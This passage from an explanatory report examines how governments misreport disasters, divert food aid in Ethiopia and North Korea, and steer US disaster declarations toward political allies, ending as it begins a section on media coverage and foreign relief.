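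Grossman found that a flood was 15 percentage points more likely than a drought to lead a government to request aid, after adjusting for the size of the disaster, the country, the year and several political and economic factors. The unadjusted rates were close, at 28% for floods and 25% for droughts. But the average drought affected 16% of the country's population and the average flood only 5%, so droughts should have led to more requests.

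Grossman argues that leaders are more reluctant to ask for help when doing so would make them look incompetent to donors. A flood comes with little warning, so a leader can ask for help without admitting a mistake, but a drought develops over months, so a late request for food suggests that the government failed to act. In 1985 Sudan's government presented conditions as normal during a severe famine, partly to protect the country's image as a regional breadbasket.

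The leaders are also protecting their chances of getting development aid, which they prefer to emergency aid. Donors usually send emergency aid through charities for a few months at a time, while development aid lasts longer and more of it passes through ministries. In Grossman's survey of officials in Niger, 80% wanted donors to increase development aid rather than emergency aid.

Looking incompetent may hurt a government. Grossman found that when a government both declared an emergency and requested aid after a drought, its economic risk rating for foreign investors was almost 7 points worse the following month on a 100-point scale. There was no such fall after floods. Requests alone also made no clear difference to the ratings, which fits poorly with this idea.

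Leaders may also ask for help more often after floods because they expect donors to agree. In Grossman's data, the United States was 22 percentage points more likely to offer help after a flood than after a drought, after accounting for what the government had declared or requested. During a long drought, a UN appeal may already be under way, so the government may see no need for a new request.

A government that doesn't ask for help may have coped alone rather than hidden anything. But Grossman took the disasters from EM-DAT, the database that earlier studies of aid and disaster deaths used, and a drought that a government hid completely might never have been recorded there.

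### Which error is commoner

When deciding whether to announce an emergency, especially a drought or a famine, governments seem more likely to stay silent about a real one than to exaggerate. Overcounting seems more common once aid is arriving and being listed as a recipient is worth money. Both can happen in the same country, as when a president plays down a drought while a village chief exaggerates the number of families it has displaced.

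The evidence for silence covers hundreds of disasters, while the evidence for deliberate exaggeration comes from a few scandals. But refugee registers probably overstate numbers fairly often. The joint statement on Uganda describes the 24% drop in Uganda's count as similar to drops in other countries that had verified their refugees. This can happen without any lying, because people have good reason to register when they arrive and little reason to report leaving.

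Verification also finds overcounting more easily than undercounting, because it starts from a list and can easily miss people who were never on it. Investigators in Congo could look into false alerts, but not into villages whose people had fled without anyone raising an alert. Adding up the known errors would therefore make exaggeration look more common than it is. A corrected headcount also can't show how many of the wrong names were lies. In Uganda, for example, there was no explanation for 97,153 people.

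## What happens when a government diverts the aid it receives?

Aid can fail to reach hungry people even when agencies have an accurate list of who they are. The host government usually controls the ports, the roads and the army, so it has more chances than anyone else to divert aid.

Suppose a ship lands 1,000 tonnes of wheat for a hungry district. Diversion could take the form of theft, if soldiers seize 200 tonnes on the road and eat it, or resale, if a warehouse manager sells 200 tonnes to a flour mill. It could also take the form of taxation, in which families collect their full rations and a local boss then demands a fifth of them. In allocation by political loyalty, the government sends the wheat to a district that supports it, which may break no law. Auditors can easily miss this because every sack may still reach a hungry family. They can also mistake wheat on a market stall for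 stolen aid when a family has sold part of its ration to buy medicine.

### Ethiopia in 1984 and 1985

Ethiopia's military government was fighting rebels in the northern regions of Tigray and Eritrea when famine struck in 1983. Estimates of the dead range from 590,000 to 1 million. Large amounts of foreign aid began to arrive after October 1984, and both sides made controlling it a major part of their military strategy, according to a 1991 investigation by Human Rights Watch.

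One chapter of that investigation, Human Rights Watch's *Starving Tigray, 1984-88*, sets the grain that the government's relief commission delivered between April and August 1985 beside the number of people in need:

| Area | Share of people in need, government count | Share of people in need, adjusted | Share of grain delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tigray** | 21% | 33% | 5.6% |
| **Eritrea** | 14% | 12% | 21.5% |
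| **Wollo** | 29% | 25% | 24.4% |
| **Area served from Nazareth** | 27% | 23% | 36.5% |
| **Elsewhere** | 9% | 8% | 11.9% |

The adjusted column adds a million people in Tigray whom Human Rights Watch believed the government had left out. That number is uncertain, because the government counted 1.33 million needy Tigrayans, the rebels' relief organisation counted 3.8 million, and each had a motive to favour its own figure. But even on the government's figures, a needy person in Eritrea received about six times as much grain as one in Tigray. On the adjusted figures, it was about ten times as much.

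Both Eritrea and Tigray had rebels, so hostility to rebels can't fully explain why the army used food differently in the two regions. Human Rights Watch argues that the army used food to pacify the population in Eritrea, but that in Tigray it mostly wanted to hold its garrison towns and keep food from a countryside that supported the rebels.

UN officials toured garrison towns in Tigray with senior government officials for four days in July 1985. The UN then claimed that 1.1 million people there were receiving between 5 and 15 kilograms of food a month. In August the relief commission distributed 569 tonnes in Tigray, or about half a kilogram for each of those people. Charities gave out more, but the main one fell well short of its target of 180,000 recipients.

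The government also used food to move people. Between 1984 and 1988 it sent about 600,000 northerners to the south and west and called this famine relief. Officials gave priority for food to villages that had filled their quotas of settlers, and withheld it elsewhere to encourage people to leave. In the rebel areas soldiers rounded people up, often where they had come to eat. After soldiers took 600 people from the town of Korem in October 1985, at least 12,000 others fled its relief shelter and lost access to the food there.

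Human Rights Watch's *Resettlement* estimates that the programme killed at least 50,000 people. Settlers died at a rate of at least 100 per 1,000 a year, about six times the normal rate for a group made up mostly of young adults. About half of the early settlers came from famine areas where many would have died anyway, so the estimate includes only 14,000 extra deaths among them. The rest of the total is 31,000 extra deaths among the other half and a guess of 5,000 for people who died while escaping.

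The French medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) publicly denounced Ethiopia's forced relocations, and the government expelled it. The expulsion probably happened in December 1985. NZPA-Reuter's *Doctors call for food ban*, a news report from January 1986, dates it to the previous month, although MSF's *Famine and Forced Relocations in Ethiopia 1984-1986* (2026) gives October. MSF then urged Western governments to suspend food aid until the relocation programme was investigated.

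Oxfam and Save the Children stayed and complained in private, even after the authorities had commandeered Save the Children's trucks to carry settlers. Human Rights Watch concluded that these complaints achieved nothing. In January 1986, soon after MSF's protest, the government halted the resettlement programme for nearly two years, but the main reasons seem to have been its high cost and poor results. In February 1988 soldiers at Korem shot about 20 people dead and forced 3,000 to leave.

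### Did famine aid buy weapons for the rebels?

The rebels ran their own relief operation in Tigray, bringing in food from Sudan. In March 2010 the BBC World Service reported that the rebels had diverted large amounts of aid to buy weapons. Its evidence included a CIA report and comments from a former US ambassador, according to iMediaEthics' *BBC issues 'ground breaking' apology to Bob Geldof, Band Aid Trust*.

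The former rebels, who by then dominated Ethiopia's government, rejected the story. So did Bob Geldof, the musician who had helped raise much of the money through the Live Aid concerts, as Global Voices' *Ethiopian ‘aid for arms’ story sparks storm* (2010) describes. After the charity behind the concerts complained, the BBC apologised that November and admitted it had "no evidence" that Live Aid money had paid for weapons, according to The Irish Times' *BBC apology over Live Aid reports*. The BBC's complaints unit also found that the programme had used the ambassador's comments misleadingly.

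The apology settled the claim about Live Aid but left open whether the rebels had diverted money from other donors. Aid could have helped them buy weapons even if no one stole any of the aid. If foreigners feed villages that a rebel army would otherwise have to feed, the army can spend more of its own money on guns.

### Ethiopia in 2023

Tigray's leaders fought another war with the federal government from November 2020 to November 2022. By the war's end, 5.4 million of the region's 6 million people relied on food aid. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the largest donor, adopted what it called a "no regrets" approach, sending more food to Ethiopia even though it couldn't properly monitor where the food went.

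USAID staff resumed regular visits to Tigray in February 2023 and discovered widespread diversion in March. In one town they found enough stolen food to feed 134,000 people for a month, according to PBS. Staff also inspected 63 flour mills across the country and found American food alongside donations from France, Japan and Ukraine, Fox News reported. They eventually found diversion in six of Ethiopia's 11 regions and one of its two self-governing cities.

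A group of donors wrote in a confidential memo that the scheme "appears to be orchestrated by federal and regional government of Ethiopia entities" and that military units across the country were benefiting, according to CTV News' *U.S. says it has suspended all food aid to Ethiopia*. The government promised a joint investigation with USAID. Tigray's interim administration held its own inquiry and released preliminary findings in June, according to allAfrica's *Suffering, Deaths in Ethiopia's Tigray In Wake of Food Shortages*. The donors' wording was cautious, and food in a flour mill shows that somebody sold it but not who gave the order.

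USAID's oversight was unlikely to catch the thieves. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) found that three officials managed 15 food grants worth $1.4 billion, and one of them also handled 30 other grants. They relied mainly on fortnightly video calls with the World Food Programme (WFP) and the charity Catholic Relief Services, both of which delivered the food and chose what to report. Staff had never seriously considered hiring independent monitors, because a contract could take more than two years to arrange. After the scandal, USAID joined an existing monitoring contract within four months.

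USAID announced a halt to food aid in Tigray on 3 May 2023, though deliveries there had apparently stopped some weeks earlier, and extended the halt to all of Ethiopia on 7 June. The WFP also suspended its food aid, but resumed distributions in October. On 14 November, USAID announced that it would resume food aid for a one-year trial. More than a month after deliveries restarted, only 14% of the 3.2 million people that agencies aimed to reach in Tigray were receiving food aid, according to TribLive.

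Nobody knows how many people the pause in food aid killed. In its first months, Mekele University researchers documented 165 hunger deaths in seven camps for displaced people, and one researcher linked the deaths directly to the pause, according to Coast Reporter's *Hunger kills hundreds after US and UN pause food aid*. The university and local health officials later confirmed 1,329 hunger deaths since the November 2022 ceasefire. Their census covered nine of Tigray's 88 subdistricts and 53 of its 643 camps, according to PBS's *Researchers have verified 1,329 hunger deaths in Ethiopia's Tigray region*.

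If the places the researchers visited were typical, between 13,000 and 16,000 people died of hunger across Tigray. But the researchers may have gone to unusually hungry places, and more than half of the period they studied came before USAID announced its pause in aid. War damage and drought also contributed. In January 2024 Ethiopia's national ombudsman reported 351 starvation deaths in Tigray over the previous six months, although the federal government had dismissed such reports as "completely wrong".

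USAID's main condition for resuming aid to Ethiopia was that the government stop influencing who received food. Igoe (2023) reports in *USAID resumes food aid to refugees in Ethiopia after theft scandal* that USAID had moved some duties away from the government by October. DW's *Ethiopia's Tigray region ravaged by deadly famine* reports that the WFP began working with local communities to identify the neediest people and registering those people digitally.

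These changes didn't end resale. In January 2025 investigators heard that USAID-branded food for malnourished children was on sale on an Ethiopian website. They found 25 listings, about half of which pictured tens or hundreds of sachets, but couldn't verify the amounts or that the goods were genuine, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *U.S.-Funded Food Commodities Diverted to Online Marketplace in Ethiopia*. Sales on that scale would be far smaller than what inspectors found in 2023.

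### Watching food aid in North Korea

Haggard and Noland (2007) estimate in *Famine in North Korea* that the country's famine in the 1990s killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3 to 5% of the population. The government appealed for help after floods in 1995, and most of the food aid that followed passed through the state's rationing system.

The World Food Programme (WFP) never had more than about 50 international staff in North Korea, and they had to track food to some 43,000 schools, hospitals and other destinations. The government barred Korean speakers from these jobs and supplied the interpreters. It kept dozens of counties closed and required advance notice of every visit. Some aid workers suspected that officials had shown them the same institution twice under different names. By 2004 the WFP was making more than 500 visits in some months, but one UN official thought the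 visits meant nothing "because there are no random visits".

Even this access depended on how badly the North Korean government needed food. After a good harvest and more aid from South Korea in 2005, the government forced the WFP to suspend its operation. In its plan for 2006, the WFP accepted a limit of ten foreign staff, who would live in the capital and could visit projects only once every three months. In 2008 the United States obtained better terms, including Korean-speaking monitors, by promising 500,000 tonnes of food. North Korea ended that programme in March 2009, after about a third of the food had arrived.

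The government closed the border in January 2020 because of Covid-19. The last international UN staff left in March 2021, and by mid-2025 the government had still not let them return. Noland judged in a later assessment that food supplies had fallen below minimum human needs, though the situation was less severe than in the 1990s. Without monitors in the country, such judgements rest on indirect evidence.

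### Where the 30% estimate comes from

Haggard and Noland estimate that about 30% of aid to North Korea, and perhaps more, went to people it was not meant for. They start from officials' incentive to divert it. In 1997 a kilogram of rice cost 0.08 won through the rationing system and about 100 won in the market, so an official could make a large profit by moving a few sacks from one to the other.

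Aid workers privately told Haggard and Noland that their own programmes lost between 10 and 30% of their aid. Good Friends, a South Korean charity, obtained what it described as an internal document that assigned half of South Korea's food aid to the army, government offices and state factories. Haggard and Noland couldn't authenticate it. South Korea had placed few conditions on how North Korea used the food. Secretly filmed videos show marked aid bags on sale in markets. Aid agencies replied that traders reuse the bags, but one video includes unopened ones.

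Finally, they checked the 30% estimate against what they knew about the country's harvests, imports and rations. If officials had diverted 10% of the aid, North Koreans would have bought about 42% of their food in markets, compared with 52% if officials had diverted half. Surveys suggested that markets were an important source of food for many people, which fits either share, so 30% is possible but the check can't rule out 10% or 50%. An author writing for the Stimson Center points out that nobody has fully proven systematic, large-scale diversion in North Korea. The estimate is best read as an informed guess near the top of the range aid workers reported.

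Haggard and Noland also think that local officials and hungry military units did most of the diverting, often to sell the food. They doubt the usual account that generals seized it. The army took its share of the harvest first, in Korean rice, and had little use for donated wheat and corn.

### When the state stops buying food

A government can profit from food aid even if all of it reaches hungry people, and a monitor who tracks the donated food will find nothing wrong. Suppose the government buys 500,000 tonnes of grain abroad each year and donors then give it 600,000 tonnes. If it cuts its own purchases to 100,000 tonnes, the country has only 200,000 tonnes more than before, and the government has saved the price of the other 400,000.

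Haggard and Noland found that North Korea's commercial food imports fell as aid rose in the late 1990s, and that the government spent part of the savings on military imports. These food imports fell much further than other imports and stayed flat when total imports recovered. This weakens the explanation, offered by some writers, that the economy was collapsing and imports of every kind were falling.

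This is more direct evidence of crowding out than the studies of disaster deaths, because the fall appears in the government's own spending. Donors may have encouraged that fall, though, since they would probably have given North Korea less if it had kept buying grain, much as American disaster grants pay less to homeowners who have insurance. North Korea's government was also unusually callous, and its spending during a famine doesn't show whether it had neglected to prepare because it expected help.

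When officials sell diverted grain, they add to the supply on the market, so the price falls and people who buy their food can afford more. Haggard and Noland think diversion probably lowered prices in North Korea as the famine eased, and that it helped private markets grow in a country that had long suppressed them.

Selling diverted food aid lowers food prices, but this is only a partial defence of diversion. Giving the food to families who would otherwise have bought some also lowers prices, because they then buy less. Selling it lowers prices more than giving it away only when it was meant for people with no money, such as orphans, who then go hungry. Lower prices also hurt farmers and give them less reason to grow food.

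### Why suspension is a weak threat

Donors can punish a government that diverts aid by stopping the aid, but this mainly hurts people who stole nothing. Suppose donors send 100 tonnes of food and the government can divert 30 of them. If it does, it has a 50% chance of getting caught, and donors cancel the whole shipment if they catch it. The government values each tonne it keeps at 1 and each tonne that hungry people eat at *w*.

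Honest delivery is worth 100*w* to the government, where *w* measures how much it cares about its people. Diversion is worth half of (30 + 70*w*), or 15 + 35*w*, so the government diverts the food if *w* is below about 0.23. If *w* is zero, it diverts unless detection is certain, because losing the shipment is no worse for it than delivering the food honestly. The threat of losing the shipment therefore works best on governments that already care about their people.

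Even a callous government usually gains something by delivering aid honestly. Haggard and Noland calculate that foreign aid made up 78% of what North Korea's rationing system distributed around 2000, so a complete halt to aid would have hurt the state as well. But South Korea and China could replace much of what other donors withheld.

USIP's *To Give or Not to Give* (2011) records a debate on whether to resume food aid to North Korea. Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, would have offered aid on strict conditions and told the government to "take it or leave it". Noland expected the government to refuse some of the conditions and thought aid should continue anyway, comparing the choice to a hostage situation. Natsios's approach could improve the terms of future aid, but donors would have to withhold food while people starved if the government refused.

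The Ethiopian pause shows that donors sometimes refuse to give in, even though the Samaritan's dilemma makes this seem unlikely. The donors also won a real concession on who chose the recipients. We don't know whether a five-month halt was necessary, because nobody tried making the same demand while food continued to arrive.

### What each remedy achieved

Donors can bypass the government, but in Ethiopia they needed either its consent or a way to avoid its army. The rebels' relief organisation and the Red Cross brought about 40,000 tonnes of food into Tigray from Sudan in 1985. At 10 kilograms per person a month, that would have fed roughly 340,000 people for a year, far fewer than needed help. Government aircraft bombed nine of the rebels' feeding and transit centres in four days that March, and USAID dropped its plan for a large cross-border operation. In 2023 donors could insist on a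 smaller government role in Ethiopia because the fighting had stopped and they supplied so much of the food. Donors never achieved this in North Korea.

Outside monitors were most effective where they could travel freely. USAID's staff uncovered the Ethiopian theft within weeks of returning to the field, after it had gone undetected during two years of remote supervision. North Korea allowed thousands of visits but no surprise ones, though the visits still made some cheating harder. In 2003, for example, a European monitor discovered that therapeutic milk, which can kill if given incorrectly, had gone to children's homes instead of the three hospitals with trained staff.

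Giving food instead of money offers limited protection against diversion. North Korea's elite had little wish to eat wheat, corn or protein biscuits, which may have discouraged them from stealing it to eat. But thieves can still sell food they don't want if the price is high enough. In Ethiopia the stolen aid was food, and USAID's reforms included a search for methods that relied less on food. Money is easier to hide, though, and the cash programmes in eastern Congo had also attracted fraud.

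Partial suspension had mixed results in North Korea. In 1997, at the height of the famine, a WFP envoy threatened to make no more appeals for the country unless he could visit the north-east, and the government opened it. A year later the WFP threatened to stop work in 50 closed counties. The government opened 11, home to 2% of the population, and the WFP cut its planned deliveries by 55,000 tonnes. Some of the counties that stayed closed may have been among the hungriest, so the cut probably hurt people whom the government was already hiding.

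Exempting the most vulnerable also proved difficult in Ethiopia. A USAID official told Congress that treatment for malnourished children had continued throughout the pause. According to the Tigrayan advocacy site Tghat, this was true of the country as a whole, but children in Tigray had lost almost all access to treatment. Restarting aid in stages worked better. USAID resumed food aid for refugees in October 2023, a month earlier than for everyone else, once the government had agreed to change how the aid reached them.

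## Do national leaders steer disaster declarations toward political allies?

The Ethiopian military government's own delivery figures show that it deprived a rebel region of grain. Favouritism by elected leaders is harder to detect, because they can help their allies simply by choosing which disasters deserve national help, and each decision can look reasonable on its own. The best evidence comes from the United States, where presidents have ruled on requests for disaster aid for decades and most of their decisions are on record.

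### From the governor's request to the president's decision

After a flood or storm, a governor who thinks the state can't cope asks FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to help assess the damage. State and federal officials inspect the damage and write a report listing the affected counties and the estimated damage per resident in each. FEMA's regional office checks the report and recommends approval or refusal. The governor then applies for a major disaster declaration, which the president grants or refuses. Tribal leaders can apply in the same way. After the worst disasters, the president can skip the assessment and issue a declaration at once.

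A declaration can release two kinds of aid. Public assistance covers at least 75% of the cost of emergency work and public repairs. For this aid, FEMA compares the expected cost with a threshold, currently $1.94 per resident, or $9.7 million for a state of five million people, according to the Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group that tracks the requests. Individual assistance goes to households and has no threshold, so officials weigh the state's finances, the kind of households affected and the total cost, according to E&E News' *Trump refused to send disaster aid to Chicago after 2 devastating storms*.

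The president can ignore FEMA's advice. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, they can declare a disaster without approval from Congress or refuse a request without explanation, and states can't challenge either decision in court. But from 2007 until April 2025, presidents approved every request for public assistance that FEMA recommended and that met the threshold, according to *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding*, an analysis for E&E News (Frank, 2026). Any favouritism in those years must therefore have affected requests below the threshold, aid to households or the damage assessment.

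### Early estimates

Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel studied declarations from 1991 to 1999 and concluded in 2003 that politics rather than need explained half of all disaster relief. In *Political Disaster*, Reeves (2011) examined more than 900 declarations between 1981 and 2004, using insurers' estimates of storm damage to adjust for need. States with very close presidential elections could expect twice as many declarations as states with lopsided ones. The pattern appeared only after the Stafford Act widened the president's powers, although Ronald Reagan also left office at about that time. Each declaration raised the president's share of the state's vote by more than one percentage point.

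Reeves measured help for swing states rather than allies, and a president seeking votes might be generous to a closely divided state run by the other party. The early evidence on allies was mixed. Richard Sylves and Zoltán Búzás found no significant partisan effect in half a century of decisions, but Reeves points out that they had no objective measure of damage. Reeves's own measure, private insurers' losses, was also imperfect because it probably leaves out damage to public roads and most flood damage to homes, which a federal programme covers.

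*Make it Burn* (2024) reports that John Gasper later found that presidents were less likely to refuse a request when the damage was greater, but that they set a lower damage threshold for closely contested states in election years. If presidents can lower the threshold for some states, the requests to examine are those near it.

### Hurricanes of medium strength

*Disastrous Discretion* (Schneider and Kunze, 2025) examines this question using every hurricane that struck the United States from 1965 to 2018. A hurricane's path and strength don't depend on who is president, and elections keep changing whether an area's leaders belong to the president's party. The same stretch of coast may therefore face similar storms under presidents of different parties, only some of whom are its leaders' allies. The researchers measured each county's exposure from the storm itself, so applicants for aid couldn't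 exaggerate it.

One study found no political bias in disaster declarations after weak or very strong hurricanes. After medium-strength hurricanes, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations as other areas.

An earlier version, *Disastrous Discretion* (2021), explains this by how the public would react to a president's decision. Refusing aid after a severe storm would cause outrage, and declaring a disaster after a minor one would look absurd. After a medium storm, a president can defend either decision, which leaves room to favour political allies.

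Averaging over all storms hides most of the bias toward political allies. Suppose a president declares a disaster after 5% of weak storms and all very strong ones, whoever governs the state. After medium storms, the president declares one for 60% of allied governors and 30% of opponents, a gap of 30 points. If one storm in eight is medium, the average gap across all storms is less than 4 points. In the 2021 version, the bias at its peak was up to eight times the average estimate. Earlier researchers who looked only for an average effect could easily have missed it.

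Schneider and Kunze attribute 8.3% of relief spending, or about $400 million a year, to bias toward political allies. A 2022 draft put it at 10% and $450 million. Both estimates are far below the half that Garrett and Sobel reported. One likely reason is that the bias disappears in the strongest hurricanes, which need the most money.

The doubling could mean that presidents gave allies help they didn't need, or that they withheld it from opponents who did. Presidents may also not be responsible for all of it. Governors from the other party may be slower to ask for help after a borderline storm, because they expect a refusal or would rather not owe the president a favour, and this would also lower their states' count of declarations per storm.

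### Bias before the president decides

In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) used the damage assessments FEMA has published since 2008 to check whether bias begins with the officials who write them. They needed a measure of flooding that FEMA hadn't produced, so they used a computer model that estimates daily river flow from rainfall, soil and terrain. They counted a neighbourhood as flooded if its peak flow reached a level expected about once every 18 months, based on its own history since 1979. They based each county's score on the total value of the homes in its flooded neighbourhoods.

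Farkas and Kim studied 4,539 cases of a county affected by one of 133 flood disasters. Officials listed the county as needing aid in 22% of these cases. Farkas and Kim compared counties in the same state that were affected by the same flood, and adjusted for lasting differences between counties.

Officials were much more likely to list a county when its flooding was worse. But in a flood of average size, a county that voted roughly 60% to 40% against the president was 4 percentage points less likely to be listed than one that backed the president by the same margin. That gap is nearly a fifth of the average chance of being listed, which was 22%. It matters because counties left off the list rarely receive public assistance later.

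As with hurricanes, the bias weakened when the damage was severe. It was no longer statistically significant when Farkas and Kim counted only neighbourhoods with flooding expected at most once every four years.

A flood in Tennessee in February 2019 illustrates the problem. According to the river model, the counties around Memphis and Nashville suffered about as much as those around Knoxville and Chattanooga. Officials listed only the counties around Knoxville and Chattanooga, which had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Those around Memphis and Nashville had voted against him. However, Memphis and Nashville are the state's two largest cities, and FEMA's reports record damage per resident, so the same total damage gives a lower figure in a more populous county. The estimate from all 133 floods is better evidence because it adjusts for such lasting differences between counties.

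Farkas and Kim think officials were anticipating what the president would want, perhaps without instructions. The senior posts in FEMA's ten regional offices can go to either career civil servants or political appointees chosen by the president. The bias in the assessment was significantly smaller when a career official held one of these posts, while having a political appointee made no clear difference. However, career officials were not assigned to these posts at random, so their offices may have differed in other ways.

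Once the president had made a decision, career officials no longer had a detectable effect on which counties received aid. A more neutral assessment therefore offers limited protection if a politician can still overrule it. The president's decisions added more bias in election years than in other years.

Farkas and Kim also found political bias in money for protective measures, where officials have more discretion, but no significant bias in money for clearing debris. They found no sign that the bias depended on which party held the presidency.

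The study covers only floods that the president declared disasters, so it can show officials leaving out counties within a state, but not the bluntest form of favouritism, in which a president refuses to declare a disaster anywhere in the state.

### Approvals since 2025

Trump has refused a larger share of requests in his second term than any president since at least 1989, according to Lieb and Wildeman (2026), in *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, an analysis for the Associated Press (AP). States led by Democrats have had most of the refusals. How large the gap is depends heavily on which states count as Democratic:

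| How the analysis grouped states | Democratic side approved | Republican side approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor and both senators, to March 2026 (Frank)** | 23% | 89% |
| **Governor only, to July 2026 (Lieb and Wildeman)** | about 60% | 80% |
| **2024 presidential vote, to July 2026 (Lieb and Wildeman)** | under 50% | over 75% |
| **Governor and both senators, Trump's first term (Frank)** | 93% | 89% |
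| **Governor only, Obama's second term (Lieb and Wildeman)** | 87% | 79% |

Kansas helps explain the difference between the first two rows. It has a Democratic governor and two Republican senators, and it voted for Trump. AP counts its requests as Democratic, while E&E excludes them because the state is mixed. When Trump announced aid for Kansas in September 2025, he thanked its senators but did not mention the governor, who had requested it. If he sees Kansas as a political ally, approvals there raise AP's approval rate for Democratic requests without being evidence of generosity to opponents.

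E&E's stricter grouping gives a clearer comparison of allies and opponents, but leaves very few cases. Trump had refused ten Democratic requests and approved 23%, which implies about 13 requests, three of them approved. Fortune (2026) reports that the next month he approved requests from seven states, including Oregon and Washington. Adding just those two would raise the Democratic approval rate from 23% to 33%.

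Chance alone can't explain a gap this large. If each of the 13 requests had an 89% chance of approval, the odds against ten or more refusals would be over ten million to one. Trump often decides requests in batches, so his decisions aren't independent, but even much lower odds would rule out bad luck.

Trump also took longer to answer Democratic-led states, averaging 80 days compared with 39 for Republican-led ones, according to Frank. E&E estimates that his refusals blocked $250 million over 14 months that every previous president would have approved. But that is less than 1% of what public assistance normally costs over such a period.

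### How a fair president could produce a gap

Approval rates don't account for how severe the disasters were, so a president who ignores party could still produce AP's figures. Suppose the president approves every request after a severe disaster and one in five after a moderate one. If three-quarters of Republican governors' requests and half of Democratic governors' requests follow severe disasters, the president approves 80% of the Republican requests and 60% of the Democratic ones.

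A president who favours allies could still approve 80% of requests from both parties if the opponents had suffered worse disasters. Approval rates alone therefore don't prove bias under Obama, when Democratic governors had an 8-point advantage, or fairness in Trump's first term, when Democratic-led states had a 4-point advantage.

Governors also choose which requests to submit. A governor on good terms with the White House may learn informally that a weak request will fail and never file it. That would raise the approval rate for allies without giving them any more aid. An opponent might file the same request in order to criticize the refusal.

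Severity could explain E&E's gap under the same rule only if about 86% of requests from Republican-led states followed severe disasters, compared with about 4% of those from Democratic-led states. FEMA's damage figures make that hard to believe. The agency had documented high levels of damage in eight of the ten cases that Trump refused. Across all states, he turned down nine public assistance requests that met the threshold: six from Democratic-led states, two from mixed ones and one from Republican-led Nebraska. But he approved a request from Oklahoma that cleared the threshold by less than $40,000.

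The largest group of refusals came in July 2026, when Trump denied New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island a combined $227 million they had requested after a February snowstorm (Frank, 2026, *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states*). FEMA had found $84.4 million of eligible damage in New Jersey, against a threshold of about $18.5 million. Rhode Island's $19 million was roughly ten times its threshold. Two days before the refusals, Trump had approved $8.6 million for Louisiana, which was close to its threshold.

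These refusals may be consistent with Schneider and Kunze even though the damage was well above FEMA's threshold, because that threshold is low. The snowstorm cost about $9 per resident in New Jersey and $17 in Rhode Island, far less than a hurricane that wrecks a city. Refusing aid after such a storm departs from precedent, but it doesn't lead to news coverage of thousands of people left homeless. The refusals may therefore fall in the middle range of damage, where presidents have always had the most freedom.

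### Stricter review or favouritism

The White House denies that politics plays a part. Its spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, said Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than any previous administration did and that federal money should supplement states' own efforts, not replace them. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, also saw the refusals as part of a policy of declaring fewer disasters.

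Early in Trump's second term, there was some evidence that he treated governors of both parties alike. After floods in spring 2025, he approved aid for households but refused it for public rebuilding in both West Virginia, which had a Republican governor, and Kentucky, which had a Democratic one, according to Scientific American.

But a stricter standard for everyone should have lowered approval rates for both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. By E&E's count, the rate for Republican-led states was 89% in both of Trump's terms, while the rate for Democratic-led states fell from 93% in the first to 23% in the second. Stricter review could explain this only if Democratic-led states' requests had become much weaker, which seems unlikely given the damage figures.

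A special rule for snow explains some of the July refusals but not all of the pattern. FEMA said snowstorm damage must be "genuinely extraordinary" and that the East Coast should normally manage on its own. But in May, Trump had approved aid for Delaware after a winter storm in late February. He also approved a request from the Mashpee Wampanoag, a tribe in Massachusetts, after a snowstorm. The Delaware approval doesn't fit the partisan explanation either, because the state has a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators.

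Trump's own announcements are the most direct evidence of motive. When he approved aid for Tennessee, he described it as a state "which I won three times!" When he approved 11 requests in September 2026, including five from Democratic governors, he praised only states that had voted for him in all three of his elections, according to the Revolving Door Project. These announcements show that he uses approvals for campaigning, but a president can boast about a decision that was right on the merits. Some emergency-management veterans told Government Executive (2026) that the refusals were not a clear-cut case of retribution.

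If Trump is punishing anyone, he seems to be punishing state leaders more than voters. The refusals in Democratic-led states mostly affected counties that had supported him in 2024. A study that compared only county votes, as Farkas and Kim did, might find no bias against counties that opposed him, or even a bias in their favour. Refusals can also hurt a president politically. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found in *Make It Rain* that voters punished presidents who turned down a governor's request.

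Cutting aid could in principle reduce moral hazard. But if approval depends on party, states allied with the president can keep relying on federal aid, and only the others have to rely less on it. The incentive would also reverse whenever the other party won the presidency, possibly before a state could finish a flood wall, which takes years to build.

Appeals have rarely succeeded. By early August 2026, Trump had reversed two refusals and upheld 15, though earlier presidents also rejected most appeals (Frank 2026, *Democratic governors appeal Trump’s denial of disaster aid*). In September he rejected the four states' appeals over the snowstorm. By 29 October he had issued 96 declarations and refused at least 33 requests, according to the Revolving Door Project. Of the refused requests, 19 came from Democratic governors, nine from Republican governors and five from tribes.

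A better test would compare requests with similar damage and the same FEMA recommendation to see whether party still made a difference. In a June 2026 letter, 17 senators asked the White House budget office for every recommendation since January 2025 and any new criteria (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026).

At the end of October, FEMA stopped publishing the list of pending requests that it had issued since at least 2012, according to Inland News Today's *Trump administration stops disclosing disaster aid requests* (2026). FEMA said it wanted its daily briefing to focus on monitoring incidents and supporting disaster operations. Researchers can still count declarations, but they now depend more on governors' announcements to count refusals. A Democratic governor has more to gain from publicising a refusal by Trump than a Republican governor does, so future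 counts could exaggerate the partisan gap. They could also miss many refusals to tribes and territories, which rarely announce their requests.

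## Do donor states steer international relief toward allies and televised disasters?

American presidents who favour politically allied US states could also favour allied countries when sending relief abroad. Foreign governments cannot deliver American votes, but they can offer oil, export orders and support at the United Nations. Donors may also respond to their own television audiences, so a heavily televised disaster could draw more help than a worse one that received little coverage.

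### Relief during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a similar Indian storm had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

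In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examine 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. USAID's disaster office responded to 19% of them, and television networks covered about 10%.

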